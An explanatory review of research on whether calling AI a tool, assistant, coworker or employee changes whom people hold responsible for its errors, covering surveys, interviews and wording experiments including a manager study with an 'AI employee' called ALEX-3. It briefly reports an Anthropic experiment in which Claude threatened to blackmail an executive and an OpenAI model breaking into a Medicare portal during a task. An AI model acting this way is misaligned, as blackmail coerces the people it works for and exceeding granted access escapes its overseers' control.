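Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied public writing about AI and how people in the industry talk about it. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. A program grouped words that tend to occur in similar contexts, and the researchers labeled each group.

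One group of words from Twitter, labelled "killer robots", includes "Putin" and "Pentagon", and a group from the newspapers, labelled "military", includes "missile". But most of these writers were probably discussing actual weapons. The method doesn't separate literal uses of a word from metaphorical ones, so it gives no figures comparable to the 10% for "tool" and 8% for "assistant" in the American survey.

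Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and identified whether AI is a tool or a coworker as one of three main disputes about AI. An interviewee they call Sergio dismissed "coworker" as "more a marketing ploy" and said AI was still a tool. Pradeep had said in 2021 that it was an assistant and not an automation. Raymond objected to building AI as a mere tool because a tool can't refuse an order. He said he had access to enough systems to do a lot of damage if he were "evil and creative", and he wanted AI smart enough to say no to him.

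The researchers point out that this dispute reduces a complicated matter to a single scale. An earlier scheme that they cite classifies AI separately by how independently it acts and how closely a human is involved, which gives four roles: tool, servant, assistant and mediator. Someone who hears only that an AI system is a "coworker" learns that it acts with some independence, but not whether anybody checks its work, which people need to know to decide how much to blame a supervisor.

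### Surveys about agents

The American survey ended before most workplaces had agents. The consulting firm BCG (2026) surveyed close to 12,000 workers in more than a dozen markets, and 30% said their organisation had built agents into its workflows, up from 13% a year earlier. Half said their company lacked clear rules for managing teams of people and AI, and nearly half named accountability for AI as one of their three main concerns.

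Far more people choose "coworker" when asked about agents specifically. For *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries, mostly about how their organisations use AI, and 76% said agents were more like a coworker than a tool. BCG sponsored the research and sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the answer.

The wording of the question probably matters more than the sponsor. In the American survey, where people could write anything, "tool" and "assistant" together made up only 18% of answers. A question that offers only these two options misses anyone who thinks of an agent as a dog or a loaded gun. Many of the 76% who said that an agent is "more like a coworker than a tool" may have meant only that it is unlike an ordinary tool. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said that AI acts as a colleague in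 their organisation now, and 26% said that it acts as an assistant, though they expected both figures to rise a lot within three years.

ITPro's *Workers view agents as 'important teammates'* reports on a survey by Workday, which sells personnel software. Most of the employees surveyed saw AI agents as important teammates "but not full members of the workforce", and many refused to have one as a manager.

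People who work with an agent every day disagree about what it is. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 users of an agent that more than 20 teams at their own company, Google, had been trying out. The agent joined group chats, filed bug reports and scheduled meetings. Its developers had given it a friendly manner so that people would treat it as a teammate. One team gave it a name and referred to it as "she". A member of another team said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Others called it a "talkative intern" and a "failing apprentice".

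These last two are unflattering employee metaphors. An intern is junior, makes mistakes and needs a supervisor, and it was unclear who supervised the agent, which one participant compared to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. A participant also remarked that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful already. So someone can call an agent an intern without judging its mistakes by the standards for interns. With 17 interviews at one company, the study can show that people hold these views, but not how common they are.

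For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft. The developers thought of systems with several agents as teams with specialised members, such as assistants and reviewers, and worried about errors spreading from one agent to the next. If a human team makes an error like that, people can ask which member should have caught it. With agents, someone has to decide whether that question makes sense or whether the whole "team" is one product.

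### Evidence from other countries

The American results may not apply elsewhere, and no comparable survey of another country exists. Smaller studies suggest that the most familiar metaphors are also used in other countries. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a review of recent research, describes one study in which Chinese learners of English compared AI to people, tools and brains, but also to food and medicine. In another, Vietnamese teachers called it a "diligent assistant", a "magic key" and a "double-edged sword". The students in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* likened generative AI to a friend, a brain and a psychologist.

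The survey of 116 countries also found regional differences. iAfrica reports that 82% of African respondents saw agents as colleagues and 18% as tools. The share who saw them as colleagues was only six points higher than among all respondents. The sample consisted of people who answer surveys about business strategy, so it does not represent the population of any country.

Researchers have repeatedly found that the media describe AI as a human being, an animal or a force of nature, and its development as a war or a race, according to a post on Making Science Public. The European Union's AI Act uses blander metaphors of journeys, wars and tools. According to the same post, nobody has yet studied the word "agent" as a metaphor in detail. In ordinary English an agent is often someone who acts on another person's behalf, like an estate agent, so even the standard name for these systems hints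 that someone else gave the instructions.

### Whom AI professionals hold responsible

In a 2025 paper on radiology, summarised by Making Science Public, Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch argue that calling an AI system an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. This is an ethical argument, not a measurement of what patients or doctors think.

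The interviews by Anthis and colleagues suggest that seeing AI as a tool does not so reliably lead people to hold the user responsible. Several interviewees saw AI as a neutral machine with no moral qualities, but they disagreed about who was responsible for the harm it does. Paul thought the culprit was obvious: "Not the AI, but the person who gave the order." Edward likewise blamed whoever applies the technology, such as a government that uses it to track dissidents. But Simon said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it, and blaming the data was the most common answer.

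In terms of the path model, this answer is incomplete, because data can't have a duty to prevent anything and somebody chose the data. Manish, a developer, told his peers that they could not shut their eyes and say "data in, data out". Simon had given a different answer two years earlier, saying that so many people build on one another's work that "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process".

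Paul and Simon both thought of AI as a machine that does what people make it do, but Paul blamed the person giving the orders and Simon blamed the data. Their disagreement counts against the idea that a metaphor determines whom people hold responsible. However, these interviewees were talking mostly about biased or misused systems, not about agents that break into a server on their own initiative.

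## Experiments that change only the wording of a description

Critics of human-like language for AI think it protects companies from blame. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. Readers then attribute the decision to the system when they should attribute it to the developer and deployer.

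Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reach a similar view from sociology and anthropology. They argue that agency is a status observers give a machine, not a property it has in some degree, and that observers may differ on whether to give it. If that is right, companies have a motive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame could then fall on the model instead of the company. They support this with social theory and a history of how AI researchers have used the word "agent", but they didn't measure whom people blame.

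The critics are right only if human-like wording makes people see more of a mind in the machine, hold the machine more responsible, and hold the company less responsible. Any of these effects could occur without the others.

There is some reason to expect grammar to affect judgments of responsibility. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs Smith who starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. Some participants read that she "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". Both versions let readers infer that she knocked it over, but those who read that she toppled it blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers have since replicated the result. The critics worry that "the AI recommended" similarly leads people to blame a company less.

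### The AI-generated portrait

An early test of this idea for AI was about art. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine learning algorithm for $432,500. It publicized the portrait as the creation of an artificial intelligence, though a Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image. The collective kept all the money, although it had apparently reused code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

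In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested two versions of a story on about 320 people. In one version a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in the other the AI was itself a kind of artist. Participants rated how responsible each party was for the outcome: the AI, the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the algorithm learned from.

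People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less responsible, as the critics would expect. But they also held the technologist more responsible. If the two groups were about the same size, these effects had a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, around three times the average of 0.11 for the political metaphors. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the artist's share again fell and the technologist's rose.

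So the wording shifted responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it. A company that develops AI agents and rents them to others would then be held more responsible, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. The customer who typed in the request would be held less responsible.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain this result, though. The AI in the "agent" version also took independent actions, while a person operated the AI in the "tool" version. Readers who gave the human artist less responsibility may have done so because the artist did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of human-like language from those of agent-like behaviour.

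### Toddlers and executives

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues changed only the metaphor used to describe a chatbot and kept its behaviour the same. Their 260 participants planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. The replies came from a person who did not know which metaphor the participant had seen. The metaphors differed in how competent and how warm they made the chatbot sound, and included a toddler (warm but not competent) and a shrewd executive (competent but not warm).

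Participants found the chatbot easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. The chatbot performed at a human level throughout, but people who had expected an executive probably judged it by a higher standard and were disappointed. By contrast, people responded better to the chatbot when they had expected it to be warm. In a separate study, people who had not yet used the system were more interested in it when the metaphor suggested high competence. A company that calls its product an expert may therefore attract more customers at first but lose them after they use it.

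This is good evidence that a metaphor can affect how people experience an AI system. Khadpe and colleagues measured expectations, usability and cooperation, but not blame. Nothing went badly wrong in the task, so participants had nothing to blame anyone for. People might be harsher on an "executive" that booked the wrong flight than on a "toddler", but the experiment doesn't test that.

### One harmful recommendation in two wordings

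Petersen and Almor's experiment is the closest to the critics' claim. They gave 122 students a short story in which "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by the company Health A.I., suggested a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice using "what it knew" about its users, then "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created a system designed to give advice from the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I.

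The students then rated the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100. The averages hardly differed:

| Party | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor point out that averages summarize these ratings poorly, because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that relies only on the order of the ratings and accounts for each student's experience with AI. In that model, the agent wording raised ratings of the AI's responsibility among students with little experience but not among those with more. This makes sense if people who don't know how a system works rely on its description to judge what sort of thing it is.

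They also report that the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility, especially among the more experienced students. This result would support the critics, but the published statistics don't fit it well. The effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should shrink or reverse as experience rises rather than grow. If the researchers coded the two versions as they did in their model for the AI, the agent wording made inexperienced students hold the company more responsible and experienced students less. That would also explain why the company's average was slightly higher with the agent wording.

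Even as the researchers interpret it, the evidence is weak. With about 60 students per version, the study could reliably detect a simple difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation, and most effects of metaphor are much smaller. The texts also differ in more than grammar, since the recommendation is called an error only in the agent version. Both versions end with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have kept the company's ratings high regardless of the earlier wording.

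### Trust in human-like products

Two larger studies found little effect of wording, although only one covered judgments of blame. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two drones or two health apps, and asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust more. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description, and the other had a plain one. The human-like descriptions used verbs of thinking, acting or communicating, or biological terms such as "neurons".

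When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. People also picked it 51% of the time when asked which product would give its users better output. With this many choices, a true preference of more than two or three percentage points either way is unlikely.

Human-like descriptions did benefit some products. In the first of the two studies, people preferred recommendation systems and personal assistants when the descriptions used verbs of thinking. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions of these products with verbs of acting, and the human-like versions still did better overall. The preference therefore seems to depend more on the product than on the kind of verb. People's comments were mostly about what could go wrong rather than about style. For example, one participant would rather trust AI to carry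 goods than passengers.

Trust is also only loosely connected to blame. Someone can distrust a self-driving lorry and still blame any crash entirely on the manufacturer.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested whether a label changes how much people blame an AI. Its 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judged three cases involving AI that assists drivers. "Trustworthy" is the more human-like label, because philosophers often argue that trust is for beings with goodwill and that machines can at most be reliable. Dorsch and Deroy expected this label to reduce blame for the AI, but average blame on a five-point scale was 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. Average accountability was 3.47 and 3.53, respectively.

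The label made people more likely to agree that AI in cars cares about our well-being. But they had read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some may only have been repeating that. Seeing the AI as more caring did not change how people blamed it. These questions were about the AI, so they don't show whether the label affected opinions of the carmaker.

### Five reading packets

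Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans without a background in computer science and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages.

Each of the five packets contained excerpts from three published articles. Two packets presented the same material about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, one in human-like language and the other in plain language. Another two did the same for recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. The fifth, which the researchers call "Doomsday", was about the dangers of AI.

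The researchers made a text more human-like by using verbs that normally describe people or by making the AI the one that acts. "AI is crafting content" does both, while "AI is being used to produce content" does neither. An article in the human-like packet on language models says that nobody fully understands "how they think", where the plain packet has "the mechanisms behind them". The plain packet on recommendation systems also names a human party more often. For example, it describes companies using algorithms to influence what people buy, while the human-like packet describes "smart engines" influencing what people buy.

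To measure responsibility, the researchers gave participants six short cases before the reading and six different ones after it. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), with no ties. The researchers averaged each party's rank over the six cases and compared the change in the human-like group with the change in the plain group:

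effect = (rank after − rank before, human-like packet) − (rank after − rank before, plain packet)

Before reading, participants in every group ranked the user as most responsible on average and the AI system as least responsible. The categories don't suit every case. The restaurant is both the user and the deployer of its chatbot, so a participant who wanted to blame the restaurant could have ranked either the user or the deployer first.

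### What the Bayes factors mean

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish a wording that has no effect from a study that is too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. The odds against an effect are then five to one only if both hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand. The researchers count a factor between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence, and above 10 as strong evidence.

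When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect. Besides responsibility, these included losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, safety testing, and whether AI is good for society. The exception was whether AI will be as good as human teachers, which was inconclusive at 1.78. These are the factors for responsibility:

| Party ranked | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
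| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI system | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |

The clearest result concerns developers and deployers, whom the critics expect to benefit. The evidence favours no effect on their rank, for each technology separately and for both together, even though the plain packet on recommendation systems repeatedly described companies as the ones acting.

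The results for users and for the AI are weaker than the last column suggests. Among people who read about language models, the human-like wording made the user seem slightly less responsible and the AI slightly more so, by about 0.06 of a place each. This is the direction the critics predict. Among people who read about recommendation systems, the differences were about as small but went the other way. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. Because they nearly cancel out, the combined differences are closer to zero than those in either group, and the factor for users rises from 2.64 and 1.55 in the separate groups to 6.67. Most AI agents are built on language models, so the inconclusive factors from that group, 2.64 for users and 2.82 for the AI, are more relevant to them.

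A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers assume. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect of about a quarter of a place in the ranking. When they halved that size and repeated the analysis for each technology, none of the six Bayes factors for responsibility reached 3. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against a moderate effect than against a small one.

A rough calculation from the published differences and p-values suggests that the average shift across the two technologies is unlikely to exceed about 0.08 of a place, or a Cohen's d of about 0.17, for either the user or the AI. An effect of d = 0.11, the average for political metaphors, is still possible.

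### The packet on AI dangers

The packet on dangers was a check on whether reading could change the participants' minds at all. If no packet had done so, they might just have been stubborn or bored. The packet included a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and warned about the technology, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

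Among the 97 people who read the article, opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell (36.87), while it rose slightly in the other four groups. So a single sitting changed some opinions, and an article's content seems to matter more than whether its verbs are human-like.

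But the packet didn't change how responsible people held users or developers. The evidence favoured no change for users (4.83) and, more weakly, for developers and deployers (3.27). It was inconclusive for the AI system (2.21), even though these readers had just read about an AI system attempting blackmail. Fear of AI and blame for particular harms appear to be fairly separate. A person can become much more worried about AI and still hold a student alone responsible for copying a wrong answer from a chatbot.

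Another possible explanation is that no reading material would have changed the rankings of responsibility. Responses to the packet show that the questions about society and safety testing can detect a change of opinion, but nothing in the experiment shows that the rankings can. A sixth packet, about companies that knowingly released faulty systems, would have been a useful check because it should raise the developer's responsibility if anything does.

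Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation, to test whether participants would pick up human-like language from what they had read. The researchers report strong evidence that the packet on dangers had this effect, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Why the results of 2020 and 2026 differ

The difference between credit and harm may not explain why the portrait experiment found an effect and the 2026 study did not. In the portrait experiment, Epstein and colleagues also tested a harm by telling half of their participants that the picture had broken copyright law and led to a fine. The effect of the agent description did not reliably depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. Credit and blame can still behave differently. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802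 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, users generally got more credit for good results if their AI had learned from their own earlier work, but mostly neither more nor less blame for bad ones. That experiment varied the AI, not the wording.

The way people answered is a more plausible explanation. Suppose someone gives the user of a chatbot 80 points, the company 60 and the AI 10. After reading that the AI "decided" to give bad advice, she raises the AI to 40. That is a big change in points, but the order of the three is the same, so it doesn't show up in a ranking. Another drawback of ranks is that the three always add up to six.

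The studies also changed the wording in different places. Epstein's participants read about a single picture, and the description of the AI was part of the story they judged. In the 2026 study, people read general articles about how AI works, then judged cases worded the same way for everyone, so any effect would have had to carry over from a passage about neural networks to a case about a restaurant's chatbot. That design is a reasonable way to test whether years of articles about "thinking" machines affect people's judgments in general, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a news report should say that an agent "broke into" a server.

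Unlike the 2026 study, the medical chatbot experiment used one vivid harm, a description within the story, and separate ratings in points. Its average ratings were still almost the same in both versions. The study was small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the art experiment's larger effect came mostly from what the AI did in the story. People may have held the AI more responsible because it acted independently.

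Familiarity with AI may also have contributed. In 2020 few people had used a system like the one in the story, so participants may have relied on the description. By 2026, 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot. If Petersen and Almor are right that experience reduces the effect of wording on how people see an AI, we should expect smaller effects now. But autonomous agents are still new to many people, so descriptions could matter more for agents than for chatbots.

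### Could repeated exposure matter?

Critics can reply that reading a few articles once is the wrong test. People see AI described in human terms every day, and an effect too small to detect in one session might add up over years. Hou and colleagues accept this possibility and add that even a small shift could matter when it affects millions of people or an important decision.

Everyone in these experiments had already heard about AI that "thinks" and "learns", so those who read the plain packet avoided such language only briefly. If years of exposure have already shaped people's opinions, a few plain pages may not undo the effect, and both groups would give similar answers.

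But the reply depends on small effects accumulating, and they may fade instead. Familiar metaphors often lose their force. For example, people who say their computer has a virus don't usually feel sorry for it. The large rise in human-like descriptions of AI in 2023 and 2024 doesn't help settle whether the effects accumulate or fade, because the systems and the number of people using them also changed over that period.

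A better test of repeated exposure would last for months. A news app could randomly assign readers to see reports that describe AI in human terms or reports that describe it plainly, then ask both groups who was responsible for a new incident. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim that repeated exposure affects these judgments remains possible but unsupported, and the single-session experiments can't refute it.

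### Should writers avoid human-like language?

Some reasons for avoiding anthropomorphic wording don't depend on blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 concerns about treating AI as human, including emotional dependence and mistaken beliefs about what a system can do. It recommends describing the particular abilities that a system has demonstrated, which is good advice for anyone who wants to be accurate.

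The case for avoiding human-like wording is strongest in laws and contracts. Brookings recommends that statutes use "decide" only for people and institutions, and that they name who has to do what. "AI verifies identity" leaves unclear who must test the system or answer for a mistake. Naming the contractor that runs the face-matching software and the developer that trained it makes this clear. The benefit comes from what the law requires, so it would remain even if human-like wording had no effect on readers' opinions.

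For journalism and ordinary conversation, the evidence that human-like verbs protect companies is weak, and avoiding them has drawbacks. Plain wording doesn't necessarily point to a person. For example, "A recommendation was generated" leaves out the company just as "Dr. A.I. recommended" does, and it is harder to read. Writers who want readers to think about the company can mention it.

Tool language can also be false when it describes an AI agent. By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company used its model to break into the Medicare portal, so saying they did would accuse them falsely. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. "The model entered the server while working on a task that OpenAI had set" fits that description, because it presents the AI as the one that acted and still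 identifies who gave it the task.

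## An experiment with managers: AI tool or AI employee

Some companies not only call an AI agent an employee but also give it a job. An executive at a logistics company told researchers about an agent called Orion, which has a job description, performance targets and the standing of "an equivalent peer on your team". *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer of the payments company Block, predicted that more companies would put agents on their published work charts. She added that agents, like human staff, "need to be developed over time".

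The Orion interview comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper from March by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). Three of its four authors work for BCG's research institute. The team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

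Companies that list agents still seem to present AI as a tool. Among managers at these companies, 76% said their organisation presents AI as a tool and 51% said it presents AI as a teammate, so at least a quarter gave both answers. At other companies, the figures were 56% and 24%.

### Reviewing drafts from ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, the managers could return for an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions:

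- The manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them.

In the second and third versions, the manager supervised the employee who wrote the drafts. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, 813 managers remained: 261 with the tool, 274 with ALEX-3 and 278 with Alex.

They scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really were errors) and recall (the share of errors that the manager caught):

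F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, her precision is 0.7, her recall is 0.35, and her F1 score is about 0.47. Missing errors and flagging correct passages both lower the score.

The managers could then ask for somebody else to review the documents. Almost everyone did so when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers repeated the question with a reward and a penalty. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if she had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

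### Results for all managers

On average, none of the main outcomes differed significantly between managers who read about ALEX-3 and those who read about a tool. Review accuracy was about 0.48 in both groups. When tickets were at stake, 46% of the tool group asked for another review, and the rate was 2 points higher in the ALEX-3 group. Managers in the tool group gave themselves 59% of the accountability, and those in the ALEX-3 group gave themselves 1.5 points less. The AI's share came closest to a significant difference, at 14% in the tool group and 17% in the ALEX-3 group (p ≈ 0.07).

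As in most of the experiments on wording, the label had little effect by itself. But modest average effects are still possible within the published margins of error. The employee version could have reduced accuracy by as much as 0.04, or the managers' own accountability by almost 7 points.

Opinions about how much authority to give the AI also hardly changed. In the tool group, 43% favoured letting the assistant make at least some decisions without a human. The share was 6 points higher for ALEX-3, a difference that could easily be chance, and 23 points higher for the human Alex. The managers were apparently quite willing to delegate, but they did not trust an AI as much as a person, even when it was called an employee.

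The introductions did have some influence. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, compared with about 69% in the ALEX-3 group. The ALEX-3 group was also more likely to report correctly who had drafted the documents. Only 76% of the tool group did so, and the analysis included the rest. If some of them thought a person or an AI employee had written the drafts, their answers may have hidden part of a real difference between the groups.

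### Managers at companies that list AI agents

The results were different for managers who had said in the survey that their own company lists agents on its charts. The changes in this table are the researchers' estimates for this subgroup:

| Outcome | AI tool version | Change with ALEX-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | Down 0.07 |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 50% | Up 22 points |
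| Accountability given to oneself | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

Opinions on delegating authority to AI changed as little in this subgroup as in the others. Managers at companies without listed agents showed almost no change in any of the four outcomes.

The last two rows mostly show a single finding, because managers were dividing a fixed total. In this experiment, most of the accountability that shifted to the AI came from the person who was supposed to check its work, and little came from the company's leaders. The leaders started with only 8% and lost about 3 points, a difference that chance could explain. This is relevant to the worry that describing AI as an employee protects companies.

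Wiles and colleagues conclude that employee framing has an effect when it is "institutionally credible", meaning that AI employees are an established role where people work. This fits the distinction between a metaphor and a real arrangement. Managers who have never encountered an AI employee may treat ALEX-3 as a figure of speech, while those with one in their department already know how to work with it.

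### Is the subgroup result reliable?

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that list agents, this subgroup had only about 60 managers in each version of the experiment. That is about as many as in the experiment with Dr. A.I., and too few to detect small effects reliably. When a small study does find a significant effect, the estimate is often too large, because a smaller one would not have reached significance. Later studies, for example, found smaller effects than the crime experiments of 2011.

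It also matters whether the researchers had planned to look at this subgroup, because survey data can be split in many ways and some splits will produce a significant difference by luck. The researchers registered the trial before the experiment began, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). The public part of the entry does not mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. According to the entry, the researchers balanced the three groups by field, by how often managers review other people's work and by how often they use AI. They had already asked in the survey whether the company lists agents on its chart, so they could have balanced the groups by that too. That they did not suggests that this split was not central to the plan. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, also writes that this split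 was not the primary registered one.

The public entry also doesn't list accountability among its main outcomes, although the paper describes it as registered. These gaps are a reason to treat the subgroup result as a hypothesis to test in the next experiment, though they aren't evidence of anything improper.

The evidence for the four changes also varies in strength. Each test compares ALEX-3's effect at companies that list agents with its effect at other companies. The p-values are about 0.004 for requests for review and 0.03 for accuracy, but 0.06 and 0.07 for the two accountability results, which are not quite significant. The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals, so the results look somewhat firmer than they are.

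Another problem is that the researchers' model for estimating the changes assumes the difference between the tool version and the human version is the same at both kinds of company. It therefore uses the answers of managers who reviewed the human's work to help estimate what managers in the subgroup would say about a tool. The assumption is false for the AI's share of accountability. Managers who reviewed a human's work gave the AI no share at both kinds of company, while those with the tool gave it 12% at companies without listed agents and 19% at companies with them. The model in effect compares a share of about 24.5% for ALEX-3 with an expected 16% for the tool, when managers in the subgroup actually gave the tool 19%.

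The published averages allow a rough direct comparison between the subgroup's ALEX-3 managers and its tool managers. In this comparison, the AI's share rises by 5 or 6 points instead of 8, and the managers' own share falls by about 5 points instead of 9. Accuracy falls by about 0.05 instead of 0.07, and requests for review rise by about 19 points instead of 22. With 60 people per group, probably only the rise in requests would still be statistically significant.

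### Other differences between the versions

The tool and employee introductions differ in more than the label. In the tool version, "you used an AI tool" that you "recently started using". In the employee version, ALEX-3 drafted the documents, has been on the team for six months and appears on the department's chart.

Each of these details could affect how carefully someone checks a draft. A person who used a tool to write a budget is its author, and authors normally answer for what they write. Someone who has worked with an assistant for six months may assume that serious problems would have come up by now. A fairer comparison would give the tool the same history, for example "an AI tool that your department adopted six months ago drafted these documents", so that only the role differed.

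These details can't explain everything, because managers at other companies read the same introductions and didn't change their behaviour. But they may have mattered more to managers who found the story believable. In that case, the six months of service could have reduced their checking, and an established tool would have had the same effect.

The experiment also can't show that putting agents on a chart causes managers to check less, because nobody randomly assigned companies to do it. Companies that list agents are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers use AI more. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, working in the technology industry or daily use of AI could account for the result, and none produced the same pattern. They don't report a test for seniority, although 43% of the respondents at companies that list agents were managers below director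 level, compared with 30% at other companies. Junior managers may be more inclined to assume that someone above them has vouched for the agent.

### Why managers might check an AI employee less

The researchers attribute the result to accountability, since people check work more carefully when they expect to answer for it. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool thinks of the draft as her own, like the output of a spreadsheet, and of any mistake in it as hers. If an employee drafts it, she is supervising somebody else's work, and a mistake seems to be the employee's. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, the paper's lead author, suggests that people who called their spreadsheet Steve might eventually be convinced "that Steve made a mistake".

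With human staff, this way of thinking does little damage because the employee can answer for the error. A company can retrain, discipline or dismiss him, and he knows it. It has no comparable way to hold an AI system accountable. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, and yet the error is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". People feel that the AI is responsible, but only humans can face the consequences, a mismatch that Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, gives another example from their interviews, a company with an AI agent named Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

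This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, except that the manager has control, because she has the documents in front of her and can refuse to sign them. The gap exists only in how she thinks about her job, and her employer could close it by telling her that she is responsible for the errors.

The accountability explanation is plausible, but some of the paper's results don't fit it well. When the researchers split the managers by company size instead, those at companies with up to 1,000 employees gave ALEX-3 about 5.5 points more accountability than they gave the tool, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. They also gave themselves almost 6 points less, though that result is weaker. Yet their accuracy and their requests for another review did not change. If feeling less accountable makes people careless, these managers should have checked less carefully too. This subgroup result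 deserves the same caution as the others, but it suggests that shifting accountability to an AI does not always lead to worse checking.

The rise in requests for review may also reflect sound judgment, though Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the study, describes it as "passing the buck". Managers in the tool group caught only 41% of the errors on average, so asking for help was often the right decision under the rules of the experiment. The researchers measured how often managers decided correctly, which meant asking for a review when they had caught few errors and declining one when they had caught many. In the subgroup that lists agents, ALEX-3 improved this measure by about 17 points. These managers found fewer errors, but they seem to have been better at recognising that the documents needed another look. Whether the company ends up with worse documents depends on how good the second reviewer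 is, which the experiment did not test.

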